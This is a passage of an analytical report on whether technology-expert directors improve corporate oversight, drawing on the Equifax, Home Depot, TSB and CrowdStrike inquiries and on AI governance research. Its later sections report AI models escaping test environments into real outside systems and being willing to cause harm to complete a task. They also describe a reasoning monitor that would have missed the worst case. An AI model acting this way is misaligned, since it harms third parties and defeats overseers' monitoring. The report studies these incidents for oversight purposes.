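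Such a study wouldn't need a very large sample if the effect is as large as expert directors believe. If 60% of experts and 30% of non-experts would notice the problem, about 42 people in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Finding 42 cyber-expert directors would be difficult but possible, and former CISOs who don't sit on boards could also take part.

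In a more informative version, researchers could set up small mock boards, randomly place an expert on half of them, and observe whether the other members ask more or fewer questions. This would test the silo-of-one argument directly, and because placement is random, the results couldn't be explained by better-run companies attracting better directors. It still wouldn't show whether spotting a gap in a report leads to fewer breaches, since that depends on what management does next.

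## What official inquiries into major failures found about boards

After a major failure, investigators can obtain emails, audit reports and sworn testimony that few companies would give academic researchers. These records can show whom a warning reached inside a company. Four well-known failures involved a wide range of boards. Hackers stole customers' data from the credit bureau Equifax and the retailer Home Depot, while the British bank TSB and the security company CrowdStrike caused their own outages.

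### Equifax: a technology committee led by a technologist

Equifax collects records of how people repay their debts and sells them to lenders. In 2017 hackers stole personal information on about 148 million people. *Data Breach at Equifax*, a Harvard Business School case study (Srinivasan, Pitcher and Goldberg, 2017), notes that of the three main US credit bureaus, only Equifax had a separate technology committee with a mandate to monitor cybersecurity.

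According to Equifax's *Proxy Statement* of March 2017, the committee also had a technologist as its chair, John McKinley, a former chief technology officer of News Corporation, AOL and Merrill Lynch. He was clearly an IT-expert director, though his biography lists no direct responsibility for security. Another member, Mark Templeton, had run the software company Citrix for 16 years. The other three were a private equity investor, a retired accounting partner and a former consumer-goods executive. The last two had joined the board in the year before the statement.

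Equifax's technology committee met four times in 2016. In the proxy statement, Equifax described the committee's job mainly as guiding technology strategy and investment, and mentioned "security concerns" at the end of a list that also covered acquisitions and research spending. The committee's charter went further, requiring it to review information security policies. But the audit committee was responsible for checking IT controls and heard from the head of internal audit every quarter. The findings that mattered most to security could therefore go to the audit committee without reaching the technology committee, although McKinley sat on both.

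The breach began with a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many organizations use to build websites. On March 8, 2017, the US government warned Equifax about the flaw, and the next day Equifax's security staff forwarded the warning to about 430 employees. Company policy required them to install the patch within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports, because neither the security staff nor the manager in charge of that system knew that it used Struts. Later scans also missed the flaw.

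Hackers got in on March 10 and started collecting personal data on May 13. Equifax had a device that inspected traffic to and from the website, but the digital certificate it needed had expired in 2016. The device was set to let traffic through uninspected in that case. When staff renewed the certificate on July 29, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once.

No director could have been expected to know about one missing patch or one expired certificate, but the underlying weaknesses were much older. In 2015 Equifax's own auditors found 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities, no complete list of the company's systems, and no procedure for confirming that anyone had installed a patch. They described the patching process as running on the honor system. Many of these problems remained in 2017, so the technology committee held at least four meetings while they were unresolved.

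Senate investigators compared Equifax with its two competitors. The last row of this table adds the committee:

| | TransUnion | Experian | Equifax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for critical patches | Under 14 days | Under 15 days | Under 2 days |
| Regular scans for weaknesses | Weekly | Weekly | Monthly, and as needed |
| Complete list of IT systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check that patches were installed | Yes | Yes | No |
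| Separate technology committee | No | No | Yes |

Of the three companies, Equifax had the strictest patching deadline but the weakest means of enforcing it. Reading the policy alone would have reassured a director, but asking what share of critical patches met the deadline, and how anyone knew, might have revealed that nobody could answer. A former chief technology officer should know to ask this. The comparison shows that a company can have a technology committee and still lack basic controls that its competitors have, but three companies are far too few to show that such committees make security worse.

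### What reached Equifax's directors

Srinivasan and colleagues trace the audit findings through management, but they don't report whether the findings reached the technology committee or what its members asked. The congressional investigators also concentrated on management. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), its staff spent 14 months on the case and reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents. Their transcribed interviews were with three former employees who had worked directly with IT. Such employees can explain why a patch was missed, but they are unlikely to know what directors discussed in private.

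The House inquiry into Equifax found a reporting structure that was bad at passing warnings upward. At most companies, the head of security reports to the CIO or the chief executive. In 2005, after a personal conflict between its head of security and its CIO, Equifax moved security under its chief legal officer, an arrangement found at only about 8% of companies. The chief legal officer in 2017 had no background in IT or security, but he represented security at the chief executive's quarterly leadership meetings, which the head of security did not usually attend. House investigators called the result an "accountability gap" between the people who set security policy and the people who had to carry it out.

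Any warning sent up this way had to pass through a lawyer and a chief executive who also chaired the board. Some of the filtering that security chiefs describe in interviews is deliberate, but here bad news could have been lost without anyone trying to hide it. The head of security learned only after the breach that the hacked website lacked standard monitoring for altered files and was connected to many unrelated databases. A private meeting between her and McKinley would therefore not have revealed either weakness, though an outside test of the network might have.

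Outside warnings were also available. In April 2017 MSCI, which rates companies for investors, gave Equifax zero out of 10 for privacy and data security, while some of its peers scored as high as 9.5. Bitsight gave it an F for application security and a D for patching. The consulting firm Deloitte had criticized its patching in 2016, according to a former employee. In March 2017 the security firm Mandiant, investigating an earlier incident, warned that unpatched systems could point to major problems. Equifax's directors could hire their own advisers at the company's expense. They could also check external ratings without management's permission, and recognize a zero as alarming without technical training.

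The directors also learned of the breach late. The CIO told the chief executive, Richard Smith, about suspicious activity on July 31, and Equifax called in outside lawyers, Mandiant and the FBI on August 2. Smith learned on August 15 that consumers' data had been stolen. He told the lead outside director on August 22 and the full board on August 24 and 25, almost four weeks after the discovery. Equifax told the public on September 7. Its expert directors therefore apparently didn't know about the breach for most of the time the company was deciding how to respond.

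Witnesses disagreed about who was to blame. Smith told the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2017 that one person in the IT department had failed to ensure the right colleague heard about the patch, and that a scan had then missed the flaw. Graeme Payne, the manager who believed Smith meant him, replied that the company's procedures never required him to forward such warnings. Srinivasan and colleagues quote him telling congressional investigators that the idea of a senior vice president forwarding every alert "just doesn't hold water". The documents support Payne on the main point, because a process that depends on one person forwarding an email was already defective. Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) reported that House staff likewise concluded Equifax could have prevented the breach by dealing with security problems it could already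 see. The disagreement matters for directors because, if Smith were right, a board could have found little in advance.

### What Equifax changed afterwards

The board's own reforms offer indirect evidence of what had been missing. It set up a special committee of independent directors to review the breach, and Equifax's *Proxy Statement* (2018) lists the changes that followed:

- The technology committee's duties now specifically included overseeing cybersecurity risk, in a way modeled on the audit committee's oversight of financial risk.
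- The CISO, the chief technology officer and the internal auditors had to report to it regularly, including in sessions without other managers.
- The committee would hire its own cybersecurity expert to assess the repairs.
- The company would tell senior people about incidents faster.
- A new CISO, recruited from Home Depot, would report directly to the chief executive.

Most of these changes concern information and responsibility, but the board also added a director with cybersecurity experience, Scott McGregor, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom. It kept McKinley as chair of the technology committee, although a group of union-linked investors had demanded the removal of both him and the audit committee's chair. This suggests that the board blamed the technology committee's mandate and reports more than its chair's knowledge.

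A reform does not always prove that there was an earlier gap. Equifax announced that technology committee members would now have to be independent directors, but all five members in 2017 already were. Equifax also had good reason to make its changes look substantial, because it was facing hundreds of lawsuits and a shareholder vote when it published the list of reforms. But directors clearly could find more time for security once they believed they needed to, since the board and its committees met 23 times in all of 2016 and more than 75 times in roughly the seven months after the directors heard of the breach.

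### Home Depot: a committee that no longer existed

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *In re The Home Depot, Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2016), the Infrastructure Committee of Home Depot's board used to oversee IT and data security. Home Depot dissolved the committee in May 2012 and told shareholders that the audit committee had taken over, but it never changed the audit committee's charter to reflect this. In 2014 hackers stole the details of about 56 million payment cards.

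Shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which investors sue directors on the company's behalf. Hunton's *Home Depot Prevails Shareholder Derivative Lawsuit 2014 Data Breach* describes their allegation that the directors had ignored their duty to oversee security. The shareholders also alleged that the company had failed to install and regularly test basic protections such as firewalls and antivirus software. They cited the dissolved committee and the unchanged charter as evidence that nobody on the board was clearly in charge.

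No trial ever tested these allegations. Before suing on a company's behalf, shareholders normally have to ask the board to bring the case, unless they can show that asking would be pointless. These shareholders hadn't asked, and Judge Thomas Thrash dismissed the case in November 2016 because they had not shown that asking would be pointless.

That decision required the judge to consider how strong the claims were. He rejected the argument that ending the committee was itself a breach of duty, because the audit committee had taken on its work. The shareholders' own complaint described managers reporting to the audit committee on data security, which made it hard to argue that the board had no system of oversight. Mintz's *A Failed Strategy* (2016) says that the court discounted the point about the charter as misleading, and that other allegations relied on hindsight.

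The judge wrote that the implementation of Home Depot's plan to improve its security "was probably too slow", according to Mondaq's *Home Depot Data Breach Derivative Suit Sent Home*. But he added that directors' decisions "must be reasonable, not perfect". The shareholders appealed, and in April 2017 the two sides asked the court to consider a settlement, as the *Joint Motion for Indicative Ruling Regarding Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2017) shows.

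The court found neither that dissolving the committee left a gap nor that the board's oversight was good. This kind of claim is very hard to win because shareholders usually have to show that directors acted in bad faith. A board could receive every report, understand half of it, approve a plan that was a year too slow, and still easily avoid liability. The case shows that responsibility for security moved to another committee, but not whether the new committee knew enough to push for a faster plan or whether the old one would have done so.

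The unchanged charter is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because a committee can do work that its charter doesn't mention, as Home Depot's apparently did. Listing a task in the charter also doesn't ensure that the committee does it. Equifax's technology committee had information security in its charter, yet the company lacked a complete list of its own systems.

Home Depot told the public about its breach six days after discovering it, while Equifax took about six weeks. By the time Home Depot confirmed the theft, a journalist had already reported it and banks had noticed stolen card numbers for sale. Equifax could wait because nobody outside the company knew about its breach. The difference in timing therefore doesn't show that Home Depot's board was better prepared.

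### TSB: questions that needed no technologist

TSB is a British retail bank that once belonged to Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015, TSB needed to move from Lloyds' computer systems, which it was paying to use, to a new platform built by SABIS, Sabadell's own IT company. In April 2018 it moved most of its 5.2 million customers in a single weekend. The customers' records arrived intact, but the new platform did not work properly. Up to 1.9 million people were locked out of their accounts, and TSB did not fully return to normal until December.

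TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and published the firm's review in November 2019. The review concluded that the platform wasn't ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS wasn't ready to run it. Testers had checked the platform's performance under load at only one of the two data centers it depended on.

In autumn 2017, TSB's managers told the board that they would miss their original November date, and proposed a new schedule that would have the bank ready about four months later. Some parts of the project were as much as seven months behind. Slaughter and May's review credited the directors with asking many sensible questions, but found that they never asked why four months would be enough, a question the reviewers called a matter of common sense.

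A director without technology expertise could probably have spotted the problem and asked about it, but an experienced technologist would probably have been quicker to distrust the answer. Managers can always say that they will run several pieces of work at the same time. Someone who has led a large migration knows how often that fails, and that project teams under pressure tend to start with the date they want and work backward.

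The board's independence was also a problem. SABIS, the supplier, belonged to the same group as TSB's only shareholder, Sabadell, which had representatives on TSB's board. A bank can threaten to drop an outside supplier that isn't ready, but a subsidiary will find it much harder to tell its parent that the parent's own IT company has fallen short. An expert director appointed by Sabadell might have understood the platform better than anyone but still been badly placed to challenge it.

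In December 2022 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined TSB a total of £48.65 million for failing to manage the migration and the risks of relying on its supplier, SABIS. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former CIO, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank supervised SABIS properly. One problem was that TSB had relied on assurances from SABIS that only stated what it expected to have ready. Abarca, who had the most technical knowledge, had accepted these assurances without checking them enough, and TSB's directors were depending on his judgment.

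### CrowdStrike: directors who knew the business

The American company CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers against hackers. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

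By the standards most studies use, few boards had more technology expertise than CrowdStrike's. George Kurtz, the founder and chief executive, had been chief technology officer of the security company McAfee. The chairman, Gerhard Watzinger, had also been a McAfee executive, and another director, Godfrey Sullivan, had run the data-analysis company Splunk.

CrowdStrike published its own analysis of the cause in August 2024. The software on customers' computers was built to handle 20 pieces of information, but the new update used a 21st. When the software tried to read the missing item, it accessed memory it was not allowed to use, and Windows crashed. An automatic check that should have rejected the update also contained an error. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because none of them required the software to read the 21st item.

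CrowdStrike could still have limited the damage by sending the update to a small group of computers first. It already gave customers some control over when they installed new versions of the main software, but it sent frequent updates like this one, which contain instructions for recognizing new attacks, to everyone at once. Speed matters for these updates because a customer who waits a day for protection may be hacked in the meantime. After the failure, CrowdStrike introduced gradual rollouts for them as well.

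The analysis covers software and testing but not the board, and there seems to be no public account of what the directors had been told about the exception. They may never have heard of it, or they may have discussed it and accepted the risk, so the outage doesn't show that they failed to ask. It does show that a company whose directors know the industry well can still make a basic mistake in how it releases its software. Experts can also share the assumptions of the managers they oversee. In a business that competes on how fast it responds to hackers, a director who had spent a career in that business might be the least likely to ask whether updates went out too fast.

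### What the experts lacked

For each failure, it is possible to write down a question that might have exposed the problem:

| Failure | Question | What a technologist might add |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | What share of critical patches do we install on time, and who checks? | Knowing that scans can miss systems that nobody has listed |
| Home Depot | What can hackers still reach until the security plan is finished? | Judging which repairs could come first |
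| TSB | Why are four more months enough if some work is seven months late? | Distrust of an optimistic answer |
| CrowdStrike | Do any updates go to every customer at once? | Knowing that such an exception might exist |

None of the questions is technical in itself, which supports the case for generalist directors, but the last column favors experts, who are better able to judge the answers.

Equifax's directors most likely lacked information. McKinley had the knowledge and the authority to call in outsiders, but the security chief was several steps away from the board, and even she didn't know about some of the worst weaknesses. Time may also have been short, since four meetings a year had to cover strategy, spending and security. TSB's directors had the relevant facts about the schedule but didn't question them hard enough, and the supplier's ownership made it awkward to do so. Home Depot's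 board had a plan but let it proceed too slowly, and the court didn't need to decide why. The public record on CrowdStrike is too thin to show what, if anything, its board lacked.

This pattern fits the idea that an expert is one link in a chain. For a director to prevent a failure, a warning has to reach the board, somebody has to grasp its importance, managers have to act on the resulting question, and the repair has to be finished in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers act 80% of the time and finish in time 70% of the time, and that an expert has a 90% chance of grasping a warning while a board of generalists has a 50% chance:

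| Chance that the warning reaches the board | Failures prevented without an expert | Failures prevented with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 15% |
| 60% | 17% | 30% |

Improving the reports that a board of generalists receives helps about as much here as adding an expert to a badly informed board, and doing both helps far more than either alone. An expert prevents nothing if no warning reaches the board. A statistical study comparing boards with and without experts would average over all of these situations and might well find little difference between them.

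### Why inquiries are persuasive and how they mislead

Regressions can't show this chain of events, because the datasets on reported breaches list Equifax simply as a company with a technology committee that had a breach in 2017, and Home Depot as one without such a committee that had a breach in 2014. The entries don't show that Equifax's auditors had found 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities, or that Home Depot's audit committee was doing the work of the committee it replaced. Inquiries also establish the order of events. McKinley joined Equifax's board in 2008, nine years before the breach, so his appointment can't have been a response to it.

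A drawback of inquiries is that they study only failures. Suppose that 1,000 companies neglect a serious audit finding and 20 of them suffer a major breach as a result. Investigators who study those 20 will find a neglected warning every time, even though 98% of the companies that neglected one had no such breach. Large companies also receive so many warnings that investigators will nearly always find one that looks damning afterwards.

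In April 2017 the risk-analysis firm Cyence put the chance that Equifax would suffer a breach within a year at 50%, and ranked its security second from last among 23 financial companies. The forecast was good, but the directors of the company ranked last might have looked worse than Equifax's if anyone had had reason to investigate them.

Because inquiries investigate failures, they almost never record an expert's successes. The director in *Inexpert Supervision* who pushed for an outside review of her company's security may have prevented a serious breach, but no parliament or court will examine a breach that didn't happen. Even if experts prevented most disasters, the public record would include only the disasters that still occurred.

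Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. "Why are four more months enough?" looks like an obvious question now, but TSB's directors, if they thought of it at all, had dozens of other possible questions to consider about branches, staffing, costs and customers. Judge Thrash's distinction between reasonable and perfect decisions helps guard against this bias. The Senate investigators' comparison of Equifax with TransUnion and Experian also helps, and it is more useful than criticism of Equifax alone because it shows that similar companies had done what Equifax had not.

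Investigators also have their own purposes. Republican staff wrote the House report on Equifax, shareholders' lawyers wrote the allegations against Home Depot, TSB commissioned its own review, and CrowdStrike analyzed its own mistake. Their factual findings are often solid because documents and software code are hard to dispute. Their judgments about how much blame belongs to the board are less reliable, and they differ on where to look for blame. Slaughter and May examined TSB's directors closely, while the House staff hardly examined Equifax's.

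Investigators could correct for some of this by applying the same methods to near misses, such as a company that found the Struts flaw on a forgotten website a day before hackers did, and checking whether a director's question contributed to the discovery. Companies have little reason to volunteer, but a regulator that can demand board papers, as bank supervisors can, could compare boards that caught a problem with boards that missed the same one.

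## What carries over to directors who oversee machine-learning risk

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine-learning risk is the risk that the models a company builds or uses fail, behave in ways nobody intended or help someone do harm. A bank's lending model might turn down good customers, or a chatbot might give dangerous advice.

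No study seems to have tested whether companies with AI experts on their boards have fewer machine-learning failures. *Guiding the Future* (2025), an academic panel on boards and AI, described research on board-level AI governance as sparse, and most existing research concerns profits or AI adoption. To assess harm, we have to consider how far findings about breaches and outages apply to machine-learning models.

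### AI experts, returns and adoption

Woerner and the rest of the MIT team drew up a new list of keywords for digital savvy when their 2019 list stopped predicting performance. The new list had 31 base words, such as "AI" and "technology ethics", and 162 with variants. They searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US listed companies with revenues above $1 billion. A board again needed three matching directors to qualify, and 26% of boards did. In the most widely quoted result, the companies with those boards had an average return on equity (yearly profit as a share of shareholders' capital) 10.9 percentage points above their industry average, while the rest were 3.8 points below it.

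In *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, Weill, Woerner and Banner present the performance gap as a benefit that AI-savvy boards bring to their companies. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) described it as "a major competitive advantage".

The study shows only a correlation. The companies with savvy boards were also worth $15.5 billion more than their industry average, and the others $5.4 billion less, so the comparison is partly between large and small companies. A company can also easily raise its return on equity without running the business any better. A company that earns $100 million a year on $1 billion of equity has a return of 10%. If it borrows $500 million at $20 million a year in interest to buy back its own shares, it earns $80 million on $500 million of equity, or 16%. A fairer test would choose the list of words in advance and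 measure the returns that follow.

*Enhancing AI Governance*, by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, used a much stricter definition of expertise. A director needed professional experience in AI or an advanced degree in it, and experience gained only by sitting on boards didn't count. The study used data from MSCI, which sells governance ratings to investors, and covered 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. Between December 2021 and June 2025, the share of boards with at least one such expert rose from 15% to 25%.

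They then asked whether boards had put their experts to use. An "integrated" expert also had to be independent, serve on fewer than four boards, have a financial stake in the company's success (or be subject to a share-ownership policy), and hold an influential role on the board. Only 14% of boards had one. Experts most often fell short because they lacked an influential role, which may be partly due to how that role was defined. The definition includes only board leaders and members of the committees for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk. An AI expert whose only role was chairing the technology committee would not qualify, unless that committee also handled one of those subjects.

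Tufford and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5, read the biographies. Analysts checked 254 of them by hand and found that GPT-5 was 97% accurate, which means it made about eight errors. But AI experts are rare, and the 254 biographies probably included only about six, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about as well. The check therefore can't show whether most of the 286 directors GPT-5 labeled as experts really were.

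To measure growth, the study applied each director's latest biography to the whole period, so a company couldn't gain an expert just by rewriting a biography. But directors who left in 2022 had biographies from before ChatGPT made AI fashionable, so the study may have missed some early experts and overstated the growth.

PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives another count, based on what companies disclose about their directors. The estimates vary as widely as those for cybersecurity expertise:

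| Who counts | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more directors whose biographies match AI and other new-technology keywords | 2,788 US companies, 2024 (Woerner) | 26% of boards |
| At least one director with professional or advanced academic AI experience | 1,120 companies, 2025 (Tufford and colleagues) | 25% of boards |
| At least one "integrated" AI expert | The same 1,120 companies | 14% of boards |
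| At least one director with AI-related expertise | S&P 500 (Axios) | 13% of boards |
| Directors with disclosed AI expertise | S&P 500, 2025 (PR Newswire) | 2.7% of directors |

The first two rows must measure different things. In the stricter study, only three boards had three integrated experts, and 286 experts were spread across about 280 boards, so few boards can have had three experts of any kind. Most of the directors the MIT team counted as savvy must have had a looser connection to AI.

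In *Strategic Directions for AI*, Li, Li and colleagues studied 1,454 listed Chinese companies. Those with a CIO had strategies more oriented toward AI, and this link was stronger where directors had AI experience. A board that understands AI may therefore help a technology executive win support for it. But the finding is no reason to expect fewer failures, because a company that uses more models has more that can go wrong.

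The closest study on risk, *Industry Exposure to Artificial Intelligence, Board Network Heterogeneity* (2024), examines how unexplained swings in a company's share price relate to its industry's exposure to AI and the variety of its directors' ties to other boards. It measures directors' connections, not their knowledge of AI, and the risk it studies is the risk to shareholders.

### What would have to be alike

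A company that uses a model to sort job applications faces different problems from one that builds the most capable models. The table compares both with an ordinary data breach:

| | Data breach | Using models | Building the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices a failure | The company, banks or police | Often customers or the press | Sometimes only the developer |
| Accepted controls | Many | Some | Many for computer systems, few for model behavior |
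| Who bears the harm | The company and its customers | Often customers, workers or applicants | Possibly people with no link to the company |
| Source of the danger | Usually an outside attacker | Usually a supplier's product, or how the company uses it | The company's own product, as well as people who misuse it |

Researchers have the most trouble with the first row, because they can't study failures that nobody records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 in which an AI system had contributed to harm. Two hand-compiled databases supplied 2,872 of them, less than a third, and the other 6,129 came from a monitor that groups news reports.

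Studies that use US company filings cannot cover most of these incidents. In 6,771 of the 9,001, no company registered with the SEC had built or used the system. OpenAI, which was not registered, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after the event. They sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations and false information, and found that in half the cases the company had never disclosed the type of risk involved in the incident.

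This test is lenient because a general sentence about the company's AI could count as a match. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The SEC has declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

These rules may change. Robbins LLP's *Corporate AI Governance and the Next Wave of SEC Scrutiny* treats the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules as a preview of what companies will have to disclose about AI. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes requiring some organizations to report AI incidents, letting others report voluntarily, and giving the public a way to submit reports. Researchers would then depend less on news coverage.

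Disclosure has also changed over time. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Boards were adding AI experts during much of the same period, so anyone comparing the two trends carelessly would credit the experts with the improvement. Allmendinger and colleagues found that disclosure rose across many types of risk at once after ChatGPT's release, which suggests a common cause.

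### A count that depends on looking

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers an unusually clear example of how a company arrives at a count of incidents. On July 21, 2026, its competitor OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests.

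According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it took one more day to identify three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. By its July 30 announcement, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

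In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment, by which time the count had changed:

| Stage | Records searched | Incidents known |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 23 | No dedicated search | 0 |
| July 23 to 24 | About 141,000 test runs | 3 |
| August | A further set of runs that the first search had missed | 4 |
| By the September report | About 481 million records of many kinds | 4 |

The count of known incidents rose from zero to three between July 22 and July 24, although the models had done nothing new. In the earlier formula for reported breaches, the chance of detection rose while the number of failures stayed the same. The fourth incident dated from January, three months before the earliest of the others, and staff found it only because they were gathering records for an outside investigator. A company that had the same four incidents but never searched for them would still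 report none, and a simple comparison would rank it as safer.

The number of incidents depends on what one counts, even when the facts are settled. The four incidents involved seven test runs, because in one case four runs attacked the same target. All of them took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four independent ones. Anthropic reports that the wider search found nothing else "of similar or worse severity", which leaves open how many milder cases there were. The total also excludes unauthorized actions by a Claude model in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats those actions separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

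The failure rate varies even more. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million records is about one in 120 million. Many of the additional records were unrelated to cybersecurity tests, so the lower rate doesn't mean the models were safer.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to complete a task. A researcher sorting incidents by cause would have classified them differently in July and September. Neither explanation is evidence of how well Anthropic's board did its job.

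### Controls that a director can ask about

At Equifax, a director could have asked what share of critical patches the company installed on time. The question is useful because security specialists agree that companies should install patches quickly and check that they have done so. EWSolutions' *AI Incidents* quotes NIST, the US standards agency, which contrasts ordinary software, for which many standards exist, with AI systems, whose risks "are in many ways unique".

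Some of the gap is closing for companies that use models. *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a guide for directors by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests regular reports on error rates, bias tests, customer complaints, incidents at suppliers and overdue repairs. It also lists model drift, the loss of accuracy when the world no longer resembles the data a model learned from. A director with an ordinary IT background could understand most of such a report.

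Some model failures would still go unrecorded. Suppose a bank's lending model approves 900 applicants and rejects 100. The bank will learn which of the 900 fail to repay, but it won't learn how many of the 100 would have repaid, because it never lent to them. A director with AI experience might know to ask for a trial in which the bank lends to a few applicants the model rejects.

Directors of the leading developers have less evidence to guide them. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that its models might behave so badly, and the company describes designing tests that predict real behavior as an open research problem. It later recreated parts of the worst incident in a simulation. The model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic says it is hard to know how worrying the lower figure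 is because of uncertainty about the test itself. A director could tell that 30% is better than 80%, but there is no accepted standard for judging whether it is good enough.

But conventional security knowledge is still useful at such a company. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. Asking who has checked that the machines are isolated is an ordinary part of security oversight, and so is asking how closely a company supervises a supplier, the weakness that regulators found at TSB. IT and cyber experts may be better at overseeing the systems around a model than at judging the model's behavior.

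### Expertise with a short life

In April 2026 MSCI's research institute discussed the findings of *Enhancing AI Governance* with senior people from large investment firms, who warned that a director's AI credentials may quickly lose relevance. They thought it mattered more whether the whole board keeps learning. The MIT team had to replace its keywords within five years, which is consistent with this warning, although changing fashions in terminology may explain the replacement just as well as changes in knowledge.

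As a rough calculation, if half of what an expert knows goes out of date every ten years, about two thirds of it is still current after six years on a board. If half goes out of date every two years, only an eighth is. A study that records expertise as yes or no would treat the director as equally expert throughout those six years. Tufford and colleagues made this assumption for their three and a half years of data. It was reasonable for counting careers but would be a problem in a study of whether expertise helps.

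Someone who ran an AI research group several years ago may know little about the latest models but still understand why a team under pressure to release one might choose tests that make it look good. An experienced technologist could have brought similar knowledge to TSB's schedule. If this understanding of how teams behave is what makes experts useful, findings about IT-expert directors should apply to AI more readily than one might expect given how fast the technology changes.

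### When other people bear the harm

A breach hurts customers, but notification laws, lawsuits and repair costs make it expensive for the company too. Directors who look after the company's interests therefore have a reason to care about security. With AI, the link between harm to others and cost to the company is often weaker.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings covered the type of risk in 67% of incidents where an AI system made errors, broke down or was open to attack, but in 2% of incidents that damaged society, such as through disinformation or harm to the news media. In one example, a change to Google's search results cut visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or after. The gap also appears within single companies, such as Microsoft, which had already disclosed the type of risk in 60% of its system failures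 but in none of the incidents that harmed society.

An expert director could protect shareholders very well and still do little about harms that don't cost shareholders money. Research on share prices is therefore a poor guide to AI risk, because investors may not react at all to harms that fall on other people. Company size adds to the problem. Amazon had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident mattered much to such a large business.

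A company's response to harms to outsiders can change when it has to pay for them. Facebook's owner, Meta, shut down the site's face-recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Among incidents of discrimination and offensive content that affected whole groups of people, the share with no matching disclosure fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. If regulators keep adding fines, harms to outsiders will become more like data breaches, and findings about breaches will become more relevant to machine-learning risk.

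### When the danger is the company's own product

A security team and a sales team both want to keep hackers out, but they may disagree when the danger comes from the product itself, because another month of testing delays revenue. CrowdStrike faced a version of this trade-off when it chose to send certain updates to every customer at once. A director at an AI developer has to judge both whether the safety team is competent and whether management will listen when its advice is costly, and a background in computer science doesn't necessarily help with the second judgment.

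An honest safety chief could also give the board a false picture, because the information can be misleading before it reaches any human. Anthropic tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents if they had been running. Some of the new monitors would have, but one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst case because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. This risk differs from the one raised in the cybersecurity interviews, where the worry was that a CISO might filter what the board hears.

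Companies that only use models have a different weakness, since they depend on a supplier for knowledge of the product. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a supplier can change a model without telling its customers. They also found that companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents involving systems they supplied, but in only 24% of those involving systems they just used. The board of a company that only uses models may therefore gain more from a director who knows how to write and enforce supplier contracts than from one who can build a model.

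### Sorting the earlier findings

The finding most likely to carry over is that directors without expertise depend on the executives they oversee. *Inexpert Supervision* traced this dependence to a gap in knowledge, and the gap is probably wider for AI, since barely 2% of directors in MSCI's sample counted as AI experts. The investors MSCI consulted widely agreed that boards' current oversight of AI is largely symbolic, which matches the interview findings on cybersecurity. The opposite danger carries over too. Tufford and colleagues warn that other directors may defer to an AI expert instead of making their own inquiries.

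Better detection should also raise the number of reported AI incidents, especially for failures that outsiders can't see. Only the developer is likely to find what went wrong in a private test, so a more inquisitive board could raise the count of those failures a great deal. When a chatbot insults a customer or a car crashes, outsiders will notice whatever the board does. Uneven press coverage is a bigger source of error in counting those incidents, and it makes small companies that journalists ignore look safer than they are.

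Reverse causation will be at least as much of a problem for studies of AI experts on boards as it was for the earlier research on technology expertise. Companies recruit AI experts because they are investing heavily in AI, and companies that invest heavily have more models that can fail. In MSCI's sample, 53% of IT company boards had an AI expert, compared with 25% of all boards. A simple comparison will probably link such directors to more incidents, just as early studies linked technology committees to more breaches.

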